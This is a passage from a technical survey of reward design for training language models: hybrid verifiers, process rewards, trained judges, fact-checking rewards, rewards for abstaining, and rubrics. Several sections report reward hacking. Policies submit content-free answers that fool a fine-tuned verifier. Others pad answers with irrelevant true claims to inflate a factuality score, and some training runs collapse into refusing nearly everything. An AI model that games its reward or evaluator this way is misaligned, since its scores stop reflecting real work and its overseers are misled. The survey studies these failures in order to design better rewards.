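This arrangement also compensates for the model's weaknesses. On DeepScaleR, one of the four maths datasets, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model working alone recognised only 77 percent of the correct answers, partly because it overthought simple comparisons. The rule alone recognised 93.5 percent, and the two together 96.8 percent. Precision fell slightly, from 99.5 to 98.6 percent. But among the answers that the rule had rejected, the model's precision was only 70 percent, so three in ten of those it accepted were wrong.

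Huang and colleagues then used this hybrid as the reward for GRPO. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on DeepScaleR with eight rollouts per prompt. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone and 57.3 after training with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7 percent longer, but further training with the rule alone did not close the accuracy gap.

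These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a difference of 2.3 points could be partly luck. The hybrid also did better than the rule on other data. On another of the maths datasets, a hybrid with a different model, the 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier general-verifier, raised the average from 58.7 to 60.6. After training on general science, the hybrid reached 45.0 percent accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.4 percent for the rule.

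### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

A small, general-purpose model already helps this much, so fine-tuning it for the job should help more. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model from their first hybrid on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning improved the model's precision and recall on stored answers.

The verifier failed in training because the policy learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted as equivalent to the reference. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the grades GPT-4o gave to samples at each checkpoint fell steeply. The run eventually collapsed, and even its best checkpoint, at 55.6, barely improved on training with the rule. Policies also hacked the verifier after about 400 steps on a second maths dataset and about 200 on general science, and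 in both cases the best policy was worse than the one trained with the rule.

To measure how common this weakness was, the team wrote 13 kinds of empty or misleading answers, paired them with 471 problems and counted how often each verifier accepted them. The table shows these results alongside the training runs on DeepScaleR. Precision and recall are averaged over the four maths datasets and cover only answers that the rule had rejected.

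| Model used after the rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Bad answers accepted in the attack test (%) | Best average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| Generative, 1.5B, not fine-tuned | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | 55.6 (hacked) |
| general-verifier, generative, 1.5B | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| xVerify, discriminative, 3B | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | Not reported |

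For xVerify, Huang and colleagues report a different measure, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, which reached 21.7 percent at step 550, compared with 15.3 percent for the rule and 20.4 percent for the best of the other hybrids. At every checkpoint they list, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. This is encouraging, but it is one run that continued only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

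Accuracy on stored answers could not have predicted these outcomes. The stored answers came from models' attempts to solve the problems, so even the wrong ones were mostly plausible. A policy under training can produce any output, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. A verifier that is good at telling 45° from 54° may not have learned to reject nonsensical answers.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of discriminative verifiers. A generative verifier writes out reasoning before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning towards acceptance, whereas a discriminative verifier gives its verdict without writing any. They also suggest that training on a yes-or-no label teaches a model to ignore features unrelated to correctness, while a model that learns to write whole explanations may pick up cues from style.

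Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate them. xVerify was trained on different data, and Huang and colleagues did not train a discriminative and a generative verifier on the same examples. Size is a less likely explanation, because a version of xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters accepted only 0.1 percent of the bad answers. Not all generative models are easy to fool, either. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 percent on average, although its maths version accepted 12.0 percent.

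The evaluator that had not been fine-tuned accepted about one bad answer in eight, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same evaluator, so a training run without exploitation does not show that an evaluator is reliable.

A verifier that works well on simple answers can also fail on more complex ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers: a rule, general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model. On DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, the choice of verifier made little difference. Average accuracy across the paper's benchmarks was 28.7 with the rule, 29.9 with general-verifier and 30.5 with GPT-OSS-120B. When the training problems had matrices,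 sets, piecewise functions and similar objects as answers, the policy rose from 13.3 to 16.3 with the rule and to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, but fell to 9.5 with general-verifier.

On 168 stored answers that were hard to compare, general-verifier had agreed with human labels 83 percent of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. However, general-verifier often disagreed with the human labels on these hard cases, and the 83 percent figure is weak evidence of how accurately it judged the answers that the policy produced during training.

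### Gains in other studies, and who graded them

TinyV also combines a rule with a learned verifier. Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 responses that their rule had rejected and had two language models grade them again. Both models judged 38.5 percent of these rejected responses correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on such cases and on synthetic ones, and used it only when the rule rejected a response. It added 6 percent to the cost of training. A version that wrote an analysis before giving its verdict was too slow to be practical.

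With TinyV, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four maths benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Most of the gain came from the team's own benchmark of 250 questions with hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent. Accuracy on the other three changed by +1.0, +0.8 and −1.2 points. TinyV seems to have improved the policy on the kinds of answer that the rule had been penalizing, with little effect on its mathematics in general. The training questions were chosen because they produced false negatives, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical dataset.

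Su and colleagues built a verifier for subjects beyond mathematics, using a Chinese collection of college exam questions in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options and translated the rest into English. They then trained a policy on 40,000 of the questions and saved the 160,000 responses it produced during training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response against the reference answer, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to reproduce those judgments. Because the responses came from a policy in the middle of training, they included some of the odd formatting that a verifier has to handle in use.

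They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three reinforcement learning algorithms, each with an exact-match rule, hard verdicts and soft scores:

| Algorithm | Exact-match rule | 7B verifier, hard | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.0 | 30.3 |

Soft scores did better every time, including when the 72-billion-parameter teacher supplied the reward. The teacher was not clearly better than the small verifier it was used to train.

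However, the same teacher also graded the test answers. Its judgments had agreed well with those of GPT-4o and people on a sample of responses, but a policy trained on them could still learn to exploit the teacher's mistakes, which would also inflate its test score. On benchmarks from outside the training data, soft scores had a smaller advantage over the rule: 50.6 against 49.6 on five maths tests, and 34.0 against 31.7 on three general ones. These results are probably a better guide to how much the policy's reasoning improved.

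Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, ran into the same difficulty with a policy that answers factual questions about pictures and can search the web first. Rewarding exact string matches gave an average accuracy of 55.7 percent on five benchmarks, while using GPT-4o's judgments as the reward gave 59.5 percent. But GPT-4o also graded the benchmarks, using the same prompt as in training. The policy trained with its judgments also used more of the permitted searches (82.6 percent, compared with 77.3), which may account for some of the gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exact match was too strict, but weaker evidence for the size of the improvement.

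### Scoring the steps

All the verifiers described so far compare final answers and, like the rules, ignore the reasoning. A policy asked how many minutes are in half a day might write, "Half a day is 14 hours, and 14 × 60 = 720." Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right, so the response gets the full reward and training makes both mistakes more likely. Lucky guesses are especially common when there are few possible answers, as in multiple-choice questions.

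A process reward model scores each step. It reads the question and the solution so far, then estimates whether the latest step is sound. In the example, it should give both steps low scores. It can also ease the problem of sparse rewards when a solution fails. If a policy writes ten good steps and then makes a mistake in the eleventh, a final-answer reward lowers the probability of all eleven, while step scores allow the update to avoid penalizing the first ten.

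The step scores need labels. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is slow. Labels can also be generated automatically by stopping a solution after a given step, having a model finish it several times and counting how often it reaches the reference answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. This score estimates the chance of success from that point, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. A mistake will get a high score if the model usually notices and repairs it, and a valid step towards a difficult proof may get a low one.

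Developers must also decide how to combine the step scores. If the reward is their sum, the policy can increase it by adding trivial but correct steps. Using the lowest score removes that incentive, but one misjudged step can then give a good solution a low reward. The DeepSeek-R1 team tried process reward models and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably, and they worried about reward hacking, as they did with other neural reward models.

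### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

A judge can instead read the whole solution, reason about it and return one score, so nobody has to divide the solution into steps. Aggarwal and colleagues trained such a judge by reinforcement learning, a method they call RLLM. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of hard problems. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the responses correct or incorrect, and the team kept a balanced set of about 19,000. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the policy, to judge these responses. For each response, it wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

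The trained judge then supplied the reward for training the policy on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a rule could not check. The team ran the training both with and without reference answers. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2 percent on five maths competitions.

| Source of the reward | Reference answer | Average after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B preference reward model | No | 36.0 |
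| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | No | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | No | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as judge | No | 43.4 |
| Rule-based check | Yes | 35.7 |
| general-verifier | Yes | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as judge | Yes | 43.2 |

The problems were selected because rules fail on them, so the rule was bound to do badly. On problems the rule could check, it reached 39.6 percent and the trained judge reached 40.9 percent, a much narrower gap than on the selected problems.

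The comparison with preference reward models is also uneven, because the best judge was four times as large as the Skywork model and was trained on labels from a 120-billion-parameter model. The Qwen3-1.7B judge offers a fairer comparison, since it was the same model as the policy and had no training as a judge. It still provided a better reward than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But writing out reasoning was not enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used in the same way, brought the policy only to 35.7 percent.

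Training the judge helped only in some cases. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on responses from other models instead of the policy's own. It became more accurate at judging those models' responses, but the policy reached only 40.4 to 41.1 percent, less than with the untrained judge. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own responses did not help either. The judge apparently needs to be stronger than the policy and familiar with the kinds of mistakes the policy makes.

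Accuracy on stored responses poorly predicted training results, as it did for the fine-tuned verifier in the study by Huang and colleagues. Giving the trained judge a reference answer made it about 10 points more accurate, but the policies trained with and without references performed almost equally well.

Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a judge of this kind can catch reasoning errors, which a final-answer check cannot. The judge does read the reasoning, but its training rewarded it only for predicting whether the response was correct. The team used GPT-OSS-120B to label correctness because the final answers were hard to verify. Finding a bad step helps the judge predict correctness when that step leads to a wrong answer. With the response that reaches 720 through a 14-hour half-day, a judge could have lost its reward by marking the response incorrect because of its reasoning.

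## Learned evaluators that check facts

The learned evaluators described so far mostly judge whether a response reaches one correct answer, but a biography may contain 30 claims about dates, places and jobs. Most of these claims have no stored reference for a rule to compare them with. Searching the text for the right names would not help much, because a false sentence can contain all of them.

A preference score needs no reference answer, but a rater who doesn't look up a date may favour the answer that sounds right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a language-model judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. When Qwen3-8B was trained with this judge's scores as the reward, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4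 percent. The judge was a prompted model, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

### From an answer to a score

Most fact checkers for long answers use the same three steps, which *EAVer* (2026) calls decompose, search and verify. Suppose the policy writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and biology."

1. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". This gives four claims: the birthplace, the birth year and the two prizes.
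2. A search engine or other retriever finds passages related to each claim.
3. A verifier, which may be a language model or a smaller classifier, reads each claim with its passages and labels it supported or not. The biology prize fails, because Curie's second prize was in chemistry.
4. A formula combines the labels. The simplest is the share of claims with support, here 3/4, or 0.75.

Researchers call this share factual precision. It concerns the claims within one response, whereas a verifier's precision concerns the responses it accepts.

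Only the fourth step is pure arithmetic. Trained models do the first and third. The second may or may not use a trained model. Some teams use BM25, a fixed formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and others use web search. Any mistakes the models make affect the final number, even though it can look like a rule-based reward.

Claim extraction can give different results when run twice on the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods and could not fully reproduce any. They scored long answers with VeriScore, a common pipeline that extracts only checkable claims and searches the web for evidence. When they scored the same responses twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses. In one biography, VeriScore gave credit twice for the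 claim that the subject was a community leader, because the second copy of the claim had a typo.

### How irrelevant facts raise the reward

Factual precision alone is easy to exploit. An answer with one true claim scores 1.0, and one with 49 true claims and one false one scores 0.98. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

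T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to reward relevance, with w equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

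Suppose an answer has 8 supported claims out of 10. Its first term is 8/11, or 0.73. An answer with 16 out of 20 has the same precision but scores 16/21, or 0.76, so the 1 added to the denominator slightly favours longer answers. Adding five true but irrelevant claims to the first answer gives it 13 supported claims out of 15 and raises its score to 13/16, or 0.81. In general, an extra claim raises this term on average if its chance of being supported is higher than the current score, which is nearly always the case for general statements.

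The policy learned to exploit this in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer beat the original model's.

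| Terms in the reward | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

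Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the result only 43.5 percent of the time. Adding the relevance term reduced the precision gain only slightly, to 23.1 points, and raised this win rate to 54.4 percent. The second version with detail had the best precision and more supported claims than the version without detail, but it had the worst win rate because the policy had padded its answers with general facts.

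The relevance term reduces the benefit of padding, but a padded answer can still outscore a focused one. In the example above, the focused answer scores 0.83 if it wins the comparison, and the padded one scores 0.81 if it loses. With seven irrelevant claims instead of five, the padded answer would score 15/18, slightly more than the focused one.

Amatya and colleagues trained the same model with this reward for about a tenth of the original number of steps. Even with the relevance term, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards. About 36 percent of the biographies contained such claims, a share no higher than for the other methods that gave long answers. Their short run therefore shows that the reward encourages irrelevant claims, but it does not show that the policy had learned to exploit this.

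Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to check answers in training and in testing, so the policy is less likely to have just learned the quirks of one verifier. But the reward and the test both use VeriScore's method, and no people checked the answers.

### Failing an answer for one contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues took a simpler approach, using a verifier that reads the whole answer alongside retrieved documents without splitting it into claims. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so adding true statements to an answer can't raise its reward, whether or not it contains an error.

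The all-or-nothing reward cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, and a reward based on VeriScore cut it to 40.6 percent. The VeriScore reward also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9. The paper describes no relevance term in the VeriScore baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the complete three-term reward would perform.

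The all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60 percent of the time and one with 30 claims passes only 21 percent of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, but a stronger penalty preserved more of the useful content. On biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing wrong ones, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

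### Checking each step of the reasoning

Reasoning models also state facts while working toward an answer. Suppose the question is who was US president when the Berlin Wall fell, and the policy writes, "The Wall fell in 1991. George H. W. Bush was president in 1991." The answer, Bush, is correct, but the Wall fell in 1989. As with the 14-hour half-day, a final-answer reward does not penalize the error.

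Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and found that most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence that comes with the question, such as passages from Wikipedia. A small verifier scores the sentence +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with filler such as "Wait". The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

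FSPO then changes the advantages within the response. Ordinary GRPO would give every token in the example the same advantage, say +1.2. FSPO gives the tokens of the false first sentence −1.2 and leaves those of the second at +1.2. In a response with a negative advantage, it makes the advantage of true sentences positive, so that training doesn't discourage a correct fact because the final answer was wrong.

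Training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems raised its share of truthful answers from 38.2 to 58.4 percent on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy rose from 48.0 to 83.0 percent on HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the correct one of two answers. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on HaluEval-QA, yet one reasoning model in the study scored 11.6 percent. The benchmark may therefore partly measure whether a model gives a usable answer, which training can improve without making the model more factual.

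A sentence can also mix true and false claims, as in "Bush, who took office in 1989, was president when the Wall fell in 1991". FSPO has to give the whole sentence one score. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to extract the claims and mark the tokens that express each one. A verifier then gives each claim a score r between −1 and +1, and only the marked tokens receive the correction.

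FARCA also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably depended on that evidence, so it gets a weight w close to 1. If the score barely changes, the verifier may have been guessing from the wording, and w is smaller. The new advantage is

$$\bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

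where A is the response's original advantage. Suppose A is +1 and the verifier scores the false date at −0.8. If removing the evidence moves the score to −0.2, the method's settings give w = 0.90, and the advantage becomes 0.10 − 0.72 = −0.62. Training now discourages the date. If removing the evidence changes nothing, w is 0.31 and the advantage stays positive, at +0.44.

This test works only if the verifier gives middling scores to facts that the evidence doesn't mention. If it scores them as low as contradictions, removing the sentence that contradicts a false date will hardly change the score, and FARCA will give little weight to a correct verdict.

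Xie and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the average score on four factuality benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| GRPO on maths only | 9.7 |
| GRPO on maths and factual questions | 23.2 |
| FSPO | 20.0 |
| FaithRL, another step-level method | 23.6 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

Training on maths alone made the model much less factual. Adding factual questions to the training made it more factual than the untrained model, even though that run rewarded only the format and the final answer. About 70 percent of FARCA's improvement over the untrained model could therefore be achieved without checking any reasoning. FSPO did worse than plain GRPO here, whereas Li and Ng had found it did better with a larger model.

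Removing either the token marking or the reliability weights from FARCA lowered its average by only about one point. FARCA also beat plain GRPO by 10 points on MATH-500, although neither method fact-checked maths problems. Better factual training may have helped with maths, but the runs may also have differed in ways unrelated to fact checking.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

An ordinary correctness reward gives 0 for a wrong guess and 0 for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such training discourages models from declining to answer. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which fine-tuning for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24 percent on average, across two pairs of models.

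*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It added a format reward and the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supported.

If the policy has a probability p of answering correctly, the expected reward for trying is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Refusing gives 1. Refusal is therefore the better choice whenever p is below 2/3, as Amatya and colleagues point out. A policy that would be right 60 percent of the time earns more by saying nothing. For any such reward, the threshold is

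$$p^*=\frac{a-b}{c-b}$$

where a is the reward for abstaining, b for a wrong answer and c for a correct one. Lowering the refusal reward to 0 would move the threshold to 1/3. At −1, a refusal would earn no more than a wrong answer, and the policy should always guess.

Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and reduced its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 78.00 to 57.67 percent. Refusals rose from 20.33 to 40.67 percent, so the share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7 percent, or 5 of the 300 questions. The model had learned to decline questions it would have got wrong, which is useful.

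The reward for refusals seems to account for most of the drop in wrong answers. With only the format reward and the fact check on the reasoning, the model gave wrong answers 80.67 percent of the time. With the format and correctness rewards but no fact check, the figure was 60.67 percent. When the team penalised refusals as much as wrong answers, it rose to 78.67 percent.

Under GRPO, a reward that sensibly ranks refusal above a wrong answer can lead the policy to refuse every time. Suppose four rollouts contain one correct answer, two wrong ones and one refusal. Counting only the correctness term, the rewards are 2 for the correct answer, −1 for each wrong one and 1 for the refusal, which give advantages of +1.35, −0.96 and +0.58. The update makes refusal more likely even though the policy can sometimes answer the question. Once refusals become so common that all four rollouts refuse, their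 rewards are equal and the prompt no longer provides a signal to attempt an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and notes that other teams had reported an "abstention trap".

Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs ended with the policy refusing 97 to 100 percent of the time. Those runs either used the learning rate from the released code, which was ten times higher than the one in the paper, or skipped an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning. With the lower rate and the initial stage, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent, so the reward does not always lead to collapse.

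They also tested the KnowRL team's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Excluding refusals, its accuracy was 5.71 percent, up from 2.00 percent for the original model. But it declined 93 percent of the questions and answered only two correctly, compared with nine for the original.

The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues has an even higher threshold. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for admitting uncertainty and 0 for a mistake, so p* is 1 and abstaining never scores lower than answering. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy from always abstaining, and in their experiment it was enough. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, the trained model abstained 55.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from about 20 to 18 percent.

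A fixed refusal reward treats easy and hard questions alike. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts the reward for refusing a question at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, so refusing a question it would get right 90 percent of the time earns only 0.1. The paper also lowers the refusal reward when the policy refuses too often across a batch. Another option is to have the policy state its confidence and penalise the squared difference between that number and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The policy then does best by reporting its true chance of being right, and it never has to withhold an answer.

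### Agreement with evidence

It is tempting to say that these evaluators reward truth, but they reward agreement with the passages they retrieve. The difference matters most when the passages neither support nor contradict a claim. The methods handle this case differently:

| Reward | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence doesn't settle it | Evidence contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Counts as supported | Counts as unsupported | Counts as unsupported |
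| Li and Ng | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Answer can pass | Answer can pass | Whole answer gets 0 |

The first reward scores a true claim the same as a false one if no evidence for it is retrieved. Ignoring claims without evidence avoids this false negative but creates a false positive, because an invented detail also passes if it is too obscure for any document to contradict.

The score can depend heavily on which documents the claims are checked against. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training, against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Factual precision was 35.1 percent with web evidence and 14.0 percent with Wikipedia. The claims and the verifier were the same, so the difference came from the documents.

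Two members of the team also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct in 97 percent of its acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. In the other 35 percent of rejections, the evidence supported the claim and the verifier had missed it.

The comparison with human annotators understates how many true claims VeriScore rejects. The annotators could use only the retrieved evidence, and the comparison treated any claim they couldn't settle as unsupported. So when VeriScore rejected a true claim because the search had found no evidence for it, the comparison counted the rejection as correct. Training on labels based on search results discourages true statements about people and events that few websites describe, and it can reward mistakes that many websites repeat.

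## Rubrics: written criteria judged by a model

A rubric lists what a response to a prompt should and should not contain, usually with points for each item. For a medical question about chest pain, one item might be telling the person to call an ambulance. A fact checker can confirm every sentence of an answer and still miss that this advice is absent. Comparing the answer with a stored reference doesn't work well either, because good answers can differ a lot.

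*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and fewer for details such as the patient's weight.

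Rubrics fall between rules and learned rewards. Rubric writers fix the criteria and points in advance, as they would for a rule, but a language model decides whether a response meets each criterion. A program could search for "150", but it could not check whether the response explains the partial correction.

### From criteria to a score

A common formula comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, for which physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points:

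$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here w_i is the number of points for criterion i, and z_i is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the highest possible total.

Suppose the rubric for the chest pain question gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for naming a heart attack as a possible cause, and −4 for recommending someone else's prescription drugs. A response that tells the user to call an ambulance and recommends the drugs, but doesn't mention a heart attack, scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Without the advice about drugs, it would score 0.625.

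A response that contains only the bad advice scores −4/8, or −0.5. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises such negative scores to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) does this only to the average over all conversations. In training, raising each response's negative score to 0 would give a harmful response the same reward as an empty one, so GRPO could not favour the empty one.

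Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use another version of the formula, which gives credit for avoiding bad behaviour and divides by the total of all the points, ignoring their signs. The example response then scores 5/12, or 0.42, instead of 0.125. Switching formulas has no effect under GRPO, because for any one prompt it adds the same constant to every score and rescales them all equally, and both changes cancel out in the advantages.

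### OpenAI's "rule-based rewards" were rubrics

DeepSeek's rule-based rewards were programs. In 2024, OpenAI used the same name for something much closer to a rubric. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke an example safety policy into propositions, short statements that are true or false of a response. One proposition says that the response contains a short apology, and another that it criticises the user's morals. A language model answers yes or no to each, and the reward uses the probability of "yes":

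$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{RM}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

R_RM is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the features φ_i are probabilities that a single proposition is true, and the others combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal".

The team fitted the weights w_i to examples instead of choosing them by hand. For a request that the policy should refuse, a model could write one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The propositions determine how these should rank, so the fitting needed no human comparisons. The team did label 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. DeepMind's Sparrow, an earlier project with written rules, collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

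The work was partly a response to problems with human labels. In one experiment, some annotators preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference in human labels often means collecting them again, whereas a developer can correct a rubric by editing a proposition.

The new reward scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness. Training on human safety labels scored 91.7 and made the model refuse too many harmless requests. However, training for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. The method depended heavily on the grader. The smallest grader model judged the propositions with 44 percent accuracy and the largest with 94 percent.

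### Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's propositions covered a safety policy that applied to many prompts, whereas Gunjal and colleagues used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote each rubric from a reference answer to the question, with about seven or eight criteria on average, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

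They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The main baseline was direct Likert scoring, in which the judge also rates from 1 to 10 but without a rubric.

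In relative terms, the best rubric reward beat direct Likert scoring by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

The implicit version, which is less like a rule, did best overall. A single generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31 percent may come from learning what this judge accepts. The 7 percent is smaller but more convincing, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

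### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which makes it possible to compare their criteria with those written by models. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct Likert rating | 23.9 |
| Likert rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
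| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. The reference seems to matter more than which model writes the rubric. Without references, rubrics written by models ranging from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o led to scores between 31.1 and 34.2. With references, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 35.9, up from 32.4 without them.

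The table also shows that much of the advantage over direct Likert scoring comes from the reference answers. The best rubric gained 12.0 points over the direct rating, but showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric gained 7.8 points.

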